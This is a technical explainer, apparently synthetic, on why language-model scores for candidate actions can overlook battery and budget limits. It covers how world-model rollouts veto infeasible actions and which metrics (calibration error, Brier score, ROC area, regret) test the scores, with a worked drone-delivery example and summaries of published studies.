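# Overconfident action scores from language models under physical and resource limits, and how world-model rollouts check them

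## How a language model scores actions, and what a world model adds

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and adapts to the result. Many recent agents use a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, to help choose actions. The model takes a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, and gives each action a score, or value estimate. It sometimes gives high scores to actions that the agent cannot carry out because of its battery, its budget, the robot's body or the laws of motion. A world model can predict where each action would lead, so that the agent can reject impossible actions before it moves.

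Suppose a delivery drone is at its depot with 40 percent of its charge left and three errands to do: taking medicine to a clinic, a spare part to a workshop and a parcel to a farm. The dispatch software uses a language model to rate the errands from 0 to 1, and gets 0.91 for the clinic, 0.90 for the farm and 0.88 for the workshop. The round trip to the clinic uses 18 percent of a full charge, the workshop 26 percent and the farm 44 percent. The drone would therefore run out of charge on its way back from the farm, even though that errand has the second-highest rating.

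Those numbers are made up. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models for running drone fleets, describes the same failure in general terms. A model may ignore a battery or weather limit, or write a plan that reads well but that no drone can fly. The survey draws this warning from the literature and does not measure scores. Few studies have directly measured whether models give near-equal high scores to actions that later prove impossible.

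### States, actions and values

The *state* describes everything that affects what can happen next. For a single drone, Han and colleagues represent it as position, remaining energy and local observations such as obstacles, nearby tasks and the quality of the radio link. *A-LAMP* (2025), a system in which language models turn a written task into a formal decision problem, also uses current position and current energy in a drone-delivery example.

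An *action* is something the agent can try from a state, and the *candidate set* is the few actions it is considering at that moment, here the three errands. The designer chooses how coarse each action is. For example, "serve the farm and return" is one action for a dispatcher but a very long sequence of actions for a flight controller.

Next comes the worth of an action. The agent collects a reward at each step, and the *value* of a state is the total reward it can expect from there on. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and afterwards follows its usual rule for choosing, called its policy and written π:

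$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_{t}\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

R_t is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over random outcomes.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses a special case in which the action value equals the probability of success, because the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. For the farm errand, which includes the flight home, we know without an experiment that this probability is zero. The score of 0.90 is therefore too high by 0.90, while the almost identical score for the clinic may be about right. Scores like these have poor calibration (agreement with observed success rates) and poor discrimination (ranking actions that work above those that fail).

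### Where the scores come from

A language model's score need not agree with the formula. Researchers began using such scores in 2022 and 2023. SayCan, a kitchen robot system that Ahn and colleagues built at Google, multiplied the probability that a language model gave to each skill's description as the next step of an instruction by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used no separate estimate of success. The language model rated the partial solutions in a search with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible", and the search dropped branches with low ratings. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning, in which one language model proposes the actions, predicts the next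 state in words and helps grade the result.

These numbers measure different things. SayCan's first factor reflects how well a phrase continues an instruction, so "take the parcel to the farm" scores high after "deliver today's parcels" however much charge the battery has. A rating from 1 to 10 is closer to a judgement of whether an action will succeed. Yao and colleagues thought such ratings need only be roughly helpful. That was reasonable for their number puzzles, because the search kept the five best-rated candidates at each step and a bad one wasted only some computing time. Relying on rough ratings is riskier for a drone, which flies one errand at a time and can be lost through a bad choice.

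The block-stacking test by Hao and colleagues had a further safeguard, since the candidate set included only moves that the puzzle's rules allowed in the current arrangement. Good results on this test are therefore evidence about using the scores to choose among feasible actions, but they don't show how the model would have scored infeasible ones.

### Limits that hold now and limits that run out

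A *precondition* is a fact that must be true when an action starts. *A Hybrid LP-RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* (2014) uses this long-standing definition from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. For example, a robot with a cup in its gripper cannot pick up a second cup, and looking at the gripper is enough to check this. *CWM* (2026), which trains a language model to score valid actions above invalid ones, treats feasibility in this sense, as whether the agent can execute an action in its current physical state.

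SayCan's results suggest how much it helps to check the present state. Over 101 kitchen instructions, the system chose a correct sequence of skills 84 percent of the time. When Ahn and colleagues removed the success estimates and used only the language score, it did so 67 percent of the time. The gap was widest on the eleven instructions that depended on the situation of the robot and its surroundings, such as an order to put a can on the counter when the robot might already be partway through the job. The full system chose correctly on seven of these (64 percent), compared with two (18 percent) when it used only the language score. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the success estimates helping because they take the present state into account.

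A *resource budget* is a quantity that actions use up over time, such as energy, fuel, money, materials or hours. *The GRT Planning System* (2011) has a notation that separates resources from preconditions. Its action for moving a truck lists the preconditions (the truck is in the first city, and the second city is next to it) and, on a separate line, the resource the move consumes, which is one unit of the first city's fuel. Each move uses little, but the total can exceed the budget. In drone delivery, *Reducing QUBO Complexity in Drone Delivery Through Classical Feasibility Preprocessing* (2026) explains that a geometrically valid route can still be infeasible because the complete mission needs more energy than the battery holds.

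In symbols, let e₀ be the charge at the start, c(s_k, a_k) the energy that step k consumes, and e_min the lowest charge the operator accepts. The plan is feasible only if

$$e_0-\sum_{k=0}^{j}c(s_k,a_k)\;\ge\;e_{\min}\qquad\text{for every step } j.$$

The condition must hold at every step, not just the last, because a drone whose battery runs out halfway cannot reach a charging station further on. *A-LAMP* sets e_min to zero. *TriDeliver* (2026), a delivery system that combines drones with couriers and cars, more realistically reserves about a tenth of a full battery.

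The drone's flight out to the farm uses 24 percent of its battery, and the flight home uses 20 because the drone is lighter without the parcel. At take-off every precondition holds: the motors work, the parcel is within the weight limit, the battery is far from empty, and its 40 percent charge is ample for the first leg. But the drone arrives with 16 percent and needs 20 to get home. The state at the depot includes the 40 percent charge but not the 44 percent needed for the round trip, which depends on places the drone has yet to reach, the load it will have dropped, and the wind on the way back. To get that total, some component has to work through the trip step by step.

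A designer could add "charge of at least 54 percent" (the 44 plus a reserve of 10) to the preconditions of the farm errand, but would have to calculate that figure in advance, and it would be wrong as soon as the route, the load or the weather changed. Checking the fuel before each step doesn't solve the problem either. *Actions You Can Handle* (2021) gives the example of a plan to drive from one place to a second and then to a third. The plan is valid when it is made, but the first leg burns more fuel than expected. The safeguard there prevents the agent from starting any action it lacks the fuel for, which leaves the vehicle stranded at the second place.

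SayCan has the same gap. It gets information about the surroundings only from the success estimates at the current decision step, so the product doesn't account for the total battery charge that a long series of skills will use.

### Simulating an action before taking it

A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, write this as ŝ_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t), where the hat marks a prediction. What the model must represent correctly depends on the task. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of the limits of a robot arm's joints, the fact that walls are solid and, for a financial agent, the consequences of a negative bank balance. A world model can be a neural network trained on recorded experience or a full physics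 simulator, but it can also be a few lines of arithmetic, such as a rule that subtracts a certain amount of the drone's battery charge per kilometre, adjusted for load and wind.

Applying a world model once gives the state after one step. Repeatedly feeding the resulting state back in with the next action produces a *rollout*, a simulated sequence of steps. The number of steps is the *horizon*. Planners often stop the rollout at a fixed horizon, add a rough estimate of the value of everything beyond it, act, and then plan again from what they observe. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this as the usual way of ranking candidate sequences with a world model.

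How far ahead a rollout extends matters a great deal when it is used to check a budget. A rollout that stops at the farm shows a drone with 16 percent of its charge and no broken constraint. The shortfall appears only if the rollout includes the flight home. If the language model that scored the errands also estimates what happens after the rollout ends, the result can again be too optimistic. Of the sixteen methods that Li and colleagues compare, five look only one step ahead. INTENT, a method in their comparison for agents that pay for the tools they use, simulates the whole task to estimate its cost.

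A *veto* is the rejection of a candidate action before execution because a check predicts that it will break a constraint. This differs from a low score. Han and colleagues express the general drone-dispatch problem as a weighted sum of costs, in which energy is one term and quality of service has the opposite sign, so a valuable enough delivery can outweigh any energy use. The endurance requirement is therefore a separate condition that every feasible flight must meet. A limit that no benefit can offset is called a *hard constraint*. The farm errand fails this constraint and is removed from the candidate set. The choice between the clinic and the workshop, both of which the drone can reach, then depends on the language model's scores.

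In this arrangement, the language model proposes actions and estimates their worth, and another component tests whether they are possible. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) were early to argue for it, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In their design, a language model generates candidate plans, and a set of external checkers accepts them or sends them back. Part of their argument, that language models cannot plan at all, is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested several models on 360 newly generated planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time of the tests, solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234.

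Despite this result, there is still reason to test plans separately. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validation program and discarded the ones that failed, because even a capable language model can produce an invalid plan. They also left numeric planning, which involves quantities such as fuel and budgets, as an open challenge.

Current systems divide the work in much the same way. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a robot-manipulation system, a vision-language model writes several multi-step plans for the scene in a single call, only to narrow the search. A learned world model then rolls out the plans, predicting compressed image features instead of full images, and a critic filters the plans step by step for physical feasibility. *PEACE* (2026), a drone system, similarly checks safety constraints outside the language model, which catches violations even in otherwise well-formed plans.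 But it plans the whole mission in advance and performs poorly when an obstacle appears or a target moves partway through.

The separation between scoring and simulation is weaker when one language model does both. WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that van Duijn and colleagues describe, uses a language model to suggest candidate actions, simulate their outcomes and score the simulated outcomes. Simulation at least makes the model spell out the consequences of an action, which may reveal a contradiction. But a model that fails to account for the battery when it scores an errand can make the same mistake when it simulates the flight.

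Each candidate action needs its own rollout, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that the number of proposals and model calls limits what an agent can do within one control period. The rollout's prediction can also be wrong. A search for the best predicted outcome tends to favour actions whose returns the world model overestimates, a weakness that *Physical AI* reports for planners that sample many action sequences. In the drone's case, a single bad parameter is enough to make the check fail. If the battery model underestimates consumption by a third, it predicts that the farm trip will use about 29 percent of the battery and leave the drone just above a 10 percent reserve, so the check does not veto the trip.

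## Measuring whether the scores separate possible from impossible actions

The score of 0.90 for the farm errand looks wrong only because we know how much charge the flight takes. To find out how often a scorer makes this mistake, a tester needs many cases with known answers. The tester samples decision points, builds a set of candidate actions at each one, determines which are feasible, asks the language model to score them, and compares the scores with their actual feasibility.

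### Building the test

A decision point is a state where the agent must choose an action, together with the history that led to it. Expert runs are a poor source of decision points because experts rarely make mistakes. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested models in a text-based household simulation. They had a planning program play each game but replaced its action with a random one about a quarter of the time, so that the states included detours and mistakes.

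For a resource budget, the tester should also sample late in the run, since a battery limit rules out little at the start of a mission. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a robot model that samples several actions and picks one. They found both successful and failed candidate actions in 6 of 48 states when they used only the first four decisions of each run, and in 13 of 64 when they drew states from the whole run. They also changed how many actions the robot executed before replanning, so timing may not fully explain the increase.

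Only these mixed states help, because if every candidate is feasible, or none is, no ordering of the scores is better than another. The infeasible candidates should also be plausible. Chen and Chen used actions that the agent could have carried out at another point in the same game, such as picking up an object from a shelf the agent has since left. To test a budget, one can keep the errands and the wording fixed and change only the battery charge. At 60 percent the drone can serve the farm and land with 16 percent left, but at 40 percent it can't. The prompt must state the charge and the consumption, or even a perfect scorer couldn't tell the two cases apart.

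One way to determine whether each candidate action is feasible is to restore the environment's saved state and execute the candidates in turn. A single step is enough to check a precondition, but checking a budget requires continuing the replay to the end of the mission, with a policy choosing the later actions. Yuan and colleagues used the same policy and random seeds after every candidate. A replay that succeeds proves that the candidate was feasible, but one that fails doesn't prove it was infeasible, because the policy may have wasted charge that a better one would have saved.

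An exact planner determines whether an action is possible by searching all continuations, but it needs the environment's rules in a form it can search. For the three errands, adding up the round trip is enough. When outcomes are random, K repeated runs estimate the success probability p with variance p(1−p)/K, so a few runs give only a rough label.

### Ways to elicit a score

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, but this produces many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge to grade candidate answers. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt received the same score in 67 percent of comparisons, and the top score was shared in 99 percent of cases. *You're Hired* (2026), which uses a language model to interview other models for a team,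 reports that all ten candidates in one pool scored 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. Both works graded text, so their results are evidence about the scoring format, not about how models account for physical limits such as battery charge.

In robot experiments, Yuan and colleagues found that a vision-language model gave every candidate action the same score in 60 percent of decisions with one numerical-rating prompt and 79 percent with another. Some of their programs for reading the replies returned zero when a reply was unreadable, so a tie can also result from a technical failure. They broke ties by taking the first candidate. Under that rule, a test that always lists the correct action first would count every tie as a correct choice, so testers should shuffle the order.

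A second method reads the model's probabilities instead of its final answer. Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Chen and Chen asked for a rating from 1 to 9 and took the average rating under those probabilities:

$$s=\sum_{r=1}^{9} r\,p(r)$$

Suppose the model puts 95 percent probability on a rating of 9 for one action and 5 percent on 8. For another action, it puts 50 percent on 9, 30 percent on 8 and 20 percent on 1. The most likely rating is 9 for both, but the averages are 8.95 and 7.1. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that taking the most likely score maps different distributions to the same number. Averaging helps less if the model reasons in writing before it answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such reasoning often concentrates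 the probability on one score, which brings the average close to the most likely score.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the drone can complete the errand, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the corresponding formula. Add up the probabilities of all the next tokens that count as a yes, and call the total m₁. Call the total for a no m₀. The score is the share that goes to yes:

$$s=\frac{m_1}{m_1+m_0}$$

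A sampled "yes" or "no" keeps only one bit of the information in the model's probability, but even candidates scored by probability can tie. Yuan and colleagues scored 1,024 candidates by probability and got only 38 distinct values, probably in part because they stored the model's outputs in a low-precision number format. Candidates tied for the top score in 33 of 64 states. Breaking the ties at random instead of taking the first candidate lowered the success rate from 50.0 to 48.1 percent, so a test report should state its tie-breaking rule.

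In the remaining formats, the model compares candidates directly. Landesberg gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which was better, with a tie allowed. Ties fell from 59.8 percent under separate scoring to 3.9 percent. Direct comparison was 78.5 percent accurate on the 3,662 pairs that had tied under separate scoring despite having different reference labels. GPT-5 therefore had much of the information needed to rank these pairs, but its separate scores were too coarse to show it. In Landesberg's stricter tests with four candidates, direct comparison didn't always improve the results.

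To turn pairwise choices into scores, one can fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each candidate a hidden strength θ and sets the probability that i beats j to

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out that this model can't represent ties, and uses Davidson's extension, which adds a parameter for them. Neither model can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Both determine only the differences between strengths. Adding 5 to every θ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the fitted numbers can't show that all the candidates are impossible, which a drone dispatcher needs to know.

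Listwise ranking shows the model all the candidates at once and asks it to rank them. *SAGER* (2026), a recommendation system, adopted this format because separate scores often tied at the top, and a strict order has no ties. But a model that can't identify which errand exceeds the battery must still rank the errands, and that part of the order is a guess. The format can also make the choice worse. One of the three models that Chen and Chen tested picked the best action 85 percent of the time when it rated actions separately and 64 percent when it evaluated all four together. Running at least two formats on the same decision points is therefore worthwhile.

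### What to compute

Give each of the N candidates a label y_i, which is 1 if the action is feasible and 0 if not, and a score s_i between 0 and 1. To calculate the *expected calibration error*, sort the candidates into bins by score. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses the common choice of ten bins of equal width. If bin b holds n_b candidates with average score s̄_b, of which a share ȳ_b is feasible, then

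$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar s_b\bigr|.$$

The formula is meaningful only if the score is meant as a probability of whatever the label records. A rating from 1 to 9 has no natural conversion to a probability. If the prompt asks how promising an errand is, a low score for a feasible but pointless errand is correct, yet the formula counts it as an error. The tester should either ask for the probability that the agent can carry out the action, or label the candidates by eventual success.

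The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between score and label, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

It splits into three parts, a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to Murphy (1973). Group the candidates by score, so that the n_k candidates in group k all have the score s_k and a share ȳ_k of them is feasible. With ȳ the feasible share overall,

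$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out the two-step proof using conditional variances. First, the average squared error within a group equals the squared distance from s_k to ȳ_k plus the variance of the labels, ȳ_k(1−ȳ_k). Second, by the law of total variance, the average of these variances across groups equals the overall variance, ȳ(1−ȳ), minus the resolution, which is the variance of the group shares.

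Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so it should be small. Resolution measures how much the feasible share differs between scores, and should be large. Uncertainty depends only on the candidate set, and equals the Brier score of a scorer that always gives the overall feasible share. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this decomposition to outcomes with more than two possible values.

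Resolution ignores direction. A scorer that gives 0.1 to every feasible action and 0.9 to every infeasible one has the highest possible resolution, and an agent that follows it will always choose wrongly. The *area under the ROC curve* does take direction into account. It is the probability that a randomly drawn feasible action scores higher than a randomly drawn infeasible one, with a tie counted as half. If A is the set of scores of the feasible actions and B that of the infeasible ones,

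$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[a>b]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[a=b]\Bigr).$$

An area of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no better than chance. The tester should calculate the area within each mixed state and then average the results, because pooling all states can hide a failure to rank actions within a state. Suppose a drone has ten possible errands. Nine are feasible when its battery is full, and one is feasible when its battery is low. A scorer gives every errand 0.9 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. The pooled area is 0.90, but the area within each state is 0.5, so the scores don't help in choosing an errand. Landesberg found a milder version of this problem. The judge's correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 within prompts.

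The next measures concern the action that the agent would actually choose, â. Its *regret* is the value lost compared with the best candidate, where Q* is the action value if the agent plays perfectly afterwards:

$$\mathrm{regret}=\max_{a}Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{*}(s,\hat a)$$

Regret can understate the harm from impossible actions. Chen and Chen measure regret in extra steps. In their household, an impossible action changes nothing and so adds one step, which is less than the average of 1.51 for a possible but suboptimal action. But a drone that tries the farm errand may be unable to act again.

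The *share of chosen actions that are infeasible* therefore needs its own line in the results. If M is the number of states, T_m the set of candidates that tie for the highest score in state m, and U_m the set of infeasible candidates there, the expected share under random tie-breaking is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|T_m\cap U_m|}{|T_m|}.$$

Finally, the *spread* of the scores within a state shows how close to uniform they are. With n candidates and average score s̄ in that state, it is the standard deviation

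$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}.$$

A small spread in scores is a warning sign, but the scores can still rank actions correctly. If every feasible action scores 0.901 and every infeasible one 0.900, the ranking is perfect. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about a learned value estimate whose median spread was 0.002, arguing that what matters is whether the small differences put the actions in the right order.

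All these figures need error bars that account for how the data were collected. Decisions from the same game tend to be similar, so Chen and Chen resampled whole games to calculate their intervals. The six mixed states in the early test by Yuan and colleagues came from only three runs, which is too few to establish whether a score ranks actions well.

### Ten candidates, all scored 0.9

Suppose an agent has ten candidate actions, four of them feasible, and the language model gives each one a score of 0.9. All ten fall into one bin, with an average score of 0.9 and a feasible share of 0.4, so the calibration error is 0.5. The Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/10 = 0.49. All 24 pairs of a feasible and an infeasible action are tied, so the ROC area is 0.5.

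Rescaling every score to 0.4 lowers the calibration error to 0 and the Brier score to (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16)/10 = 0.24. The ROC area is still 0.5, and an agent that breaks ties at random still picks an infeasible action six times in ten. The table also includes a scorer that gives 0.9 to the feasible actions and 0.8 to the others. Uncertainty is 0.24 in every row.

| Scores | Calibration error | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | ROC area | Infeasible choices |
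|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| All 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Feasible 0.9, infeasible 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.24 | 1 | 0% |

The scorer in the last row has the worst calibration error of the three but never chooses an impossible action. Mapping its scores of 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0 removes the error completely. No rescaling can make the scorer in the top row separate possible from impossible actions, because it gives both the same score and any function of the score maps equal inputs to equal outputs.

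Calibration error also depends on the share of feasible actions in the tester's candidate set. If nine of the ten actions were feasible, scoring all ten at 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated, but the ROC area would still be 0.5. A calibration figure from an artificial mix of candidates therefore doesn't apply to an agent that meets a different mix.

Something close to the shift from 0.9 to 0.4 happens in practice. Hathidara trained a language-model agent to state its chance of completing a task, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But its average stated confidence also fell, from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning this base rate, and uses the ROC area and success among the most confident steps as evidence that the scores separate successes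 from failures.

Some recalibration methods destroy information. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined one that replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin. On a 100-class image dataset, this method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than 90 percent, but accuracy fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent because different predictions had become equal. Fitting a smooth rising curve instead kept accuracy at 77.3 percent but improved calibration much less.

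### Why a constant score adds nothing to a ranking

Many systems combine a language model's score with another signal. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* that a uniform score can't contribute to the total. They train one language model to write out its reasoning on a problem, and a second, fixed model then uses that reasoning to produce the answer. In the relevant variant, half of the reward depends on whether the answer is right. The other half is a judge's score for the reasoning multiplied by how much the reasoning improves the second model's chance of success.

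Let q_i be the chance of success with reasoning i, and q₀ the chance without any. Suppose the judge gives the same score c, between 0 and 1, to every piece of reasoning on a problem. The expected reward is then

$$r_i=\tfrac12 q_i+\tfrac12\,c\,(q_i-q_0)=\tfrac12(1+c)\,q_i-\tfrac12\,c\,q_0 .$$

The last term is the same for every i, and the factor ½(1+c) is positive. So r_i is larger than r_j exactly when q_i is larger than q_j, and the judge has no effect on the order. The same holds for a sum with one constant term or a product with one positive constant factor. In SayCan's product, for example, if the language score were uniform, the learned estimates of success alone would determine the ranking.

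The judge in their experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came close to this case. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged pieces of reasoning. Training with this judge led to an average of 51.5 percent on four sets of programming problems, compared with 52.3 percent without a judge. The lemma implies that these two results should be similar. The average was 54.9 percent after training with a scoring model that Han, Shi and colleagues had taught to tell sound reasoning from deliberately flawed reasoning on the same problem.

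The proof requires exactly equal scores. Small differences in score still break ties between otherwise equal candidates, even when those differences are unrelated to feasibility. With no separate battery check, the drone's scores of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88 put the farm ahead of the workshop by 0.02.

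## What tests of language models have found

Language models can have three faults that are easy to confuse. Their scores can be too high, as when a model predicts a 77 percent success rate on its tasks and achieves 22 percent. Their scores can also be too close together to be much use for ranking actions. Finally, their plans can contain steps nobody could carry out. A model can have any of these faults without the others. Scores that are too high can still rank actions correctly, as in the earlier example with 0.9 and 0.8, and a model may write an impossible plan that it would have rated poorly if asked.

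The household test by Chen and Chen appears to be the only published study in which unmodified language models rate actions that are physically impossible in the current state, though a wider search might find others. Its result is partly reassuring, because the larger models seldom chose an action that the agent could not execute. But the household is a familiar test environment, and its impossible actions break preconditions, which a model can check against the current state. No published study appears to have unmodified models rate actions that a battery or another physical budget rules out.

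Two other works provide related evidence. Yuan and colleagues recorded scores for robot actions that later succeeded or failed, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the action was impossible. The scorer in *CWM* rates valid and physically incorrect actions in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation. It is a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with extra training for this task, so its scores are weak evidence about models without that training.

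### Judging whether a budget is enough

The nearest substitute for a battery test is to ask a model whether it can finish a task with what remains of a budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in this way. Each model first worked through a task with no budget limit while the testers logged the resources it used. The testers then replayed the run up to each turn and asked the same model to give a lower and an upper bound on the resources it still needed, or to answer "impossible".

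In three of the four environments (a box-pushing puzzle, a question-answering task with a search engine, and software repair), the budget limits how many tokens or turns the model can use. The fourth, Warehouse, has a budget closer to a physical one. It simulates a manufacturing firm over 24 weeks, with limits on spending, time and storage space. Lin and colleagues set the cash targets and limits so that half of the recorded runs met them all.

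They graded the verdicts with the F1 score, which combines precision P (how often an answer is right when the model gives it) and recall R (the share of relevant cases it catches) as 2PR/(P+R). They calculated it separately for "feasible" and "impossible" and averaged the two. A model that calls every Warehouse run feasible has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1 on the first answer and gets zero on the second, so its average is

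$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{2\cdot\frac12\cdot 1}{\frac12+1}+0\right)=\tfrac13 .$$

At the first turn, both Claude models scored 33.3 percent, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. The other three scored between 35 and 42 percent. Over all turns, the five models scored between 61 and 67 percent, so their verdicts were more informative once they had seen part of the run.

This result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because "impossible" here means that the recorded run missed the target or broke a limit, and the model made that run without knowing the limits. A more careful run might have stayed within them, so a model that answers "feasible" may be wrong about its own spending but right that the firm could have met the target.

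The cost estimates show a clearer bias. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of the runs, estimates of the remaining cost were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still output "feasible" more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and mostly changed their verdict in the last fifth of the run. In the search task, where runs were short, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run.

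Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at estimating how much of a resource the tasks would use (the correlation was about 0.35). Lin and colleagues also compared the models' Warehouse estimates with a simple rule that assumes resource use will continue at its average rate so far. The models usually beat the rule on storage space, but the rule was often competitive on money.

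Even so, the "impossible" verdicts were useful when they came. Stopping each run at the first such verdict would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, report much better recognition of impossible budgets. They used block-stacking puzzles in which every move has a cost, for example 1 for picking up a block and 3 for stacking it. When the budget was too small for even the cheapest plan, GPT-4.1 recognised this in 100 percent of two-step puzzles, 98 percent of four-step puzzles and 73 percent of twelve-step puzzles.

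This is the strongest evidence that a language model can notice an insufficient budget, but Zhang and Liu give no rate of false alarms, and a model that called every budget too small would score 100 percent. When the budget exactly equalled the cost of the cheapest plan, the tested model found a valid plan for 57 percent of two-step puzzles, 14 percent of four-step puzzles, 2 percent of six-step puzzles and none of the longer ones. Some of these failures may have been false alarms, and others may have been plans that cost too much.

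Models that could otherwise solve the puzzles did much worse with a tight budget. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96 percent of the eight-step puzzles with no limit, 15 percent with a budget slightly above the minimum, and none with the exact minimum. The last condition is severe because any plan that uses more than the minimum fails, but the drop suggests that skill at reaching a goal doesn't carry over to reaching it within a budget.

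Zhang and Liu's remedy is a tree search that keeps track of the remaining budget T. From the starting state, the search repeatedly moves to the action with the highest value of

$$v(s,a)=Q(s,a,T)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s')}},$$

where Q is the current estimate of the action's value, s′ is the state it leads to, N counts earlier visits, and w sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. At the edge of the explored tree, the language model proposes further actions and rates them in words, which the program converts to numbers from 0.01 for "impossible" to 1 for "almost certain". A separate program with the puzzle's exact rules works out each next state, and the search subtracts the price of each move from T. It stops following a branch when the money runs out. A branch that reaches the goal earns 100 minus its cost, and the search uses this reward to update Q along the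 path.

With GPT-4.1 and a tight budget, the search solved 95 percent of two-step puzzles, 91 percent of four-step ones and 71 percent of six-step ones. With no budget limit it solved 97, 96 and 76 percent, so the budget was no longer the main obstacle. Puzzle length was still a major obstacle, and the search solved only 6 percent of twelve-step puzzles. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's ratings and how much from exact rules and bookkeeping.

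### Impossible tasks and impossible steps

Other tests do report false alarms. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 planning tasks described in ordinary English, from stacking blocks to assigning hospital beds. Each task also had a formal set of rules, which a validation program used to check every action. Ten of the tasks had no solution. In a delivery task, for instance, the testers had removed the only truck in the destination city.

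One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three designs for agents that act step by step. The models almost always attempted a task, whether or not it could be solved. They recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. More than half of the successes with complete plans came from a single task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. On solvable tasks, the models wrongly claimed that no plan existed once in 1,440 attempts.

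That reluctance to say "unsolvable" may partly explain the difference from GPT-4.1's detection rates. A model more willing to give that answer would catch more impossible tasks but also reject more possible ones. The difference may also arise because GPT-4.1 is newer and its puzzles stated the resources each move would use.

Many of the plans were also impossible. With each prompting method, between 46 and 64 percent of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that broke the rules, and these plans made up 89 percent of the failures. The best result came from GPT-4o when it was prompted to reason first. It solved 77.5 percent of the solvable tasks.

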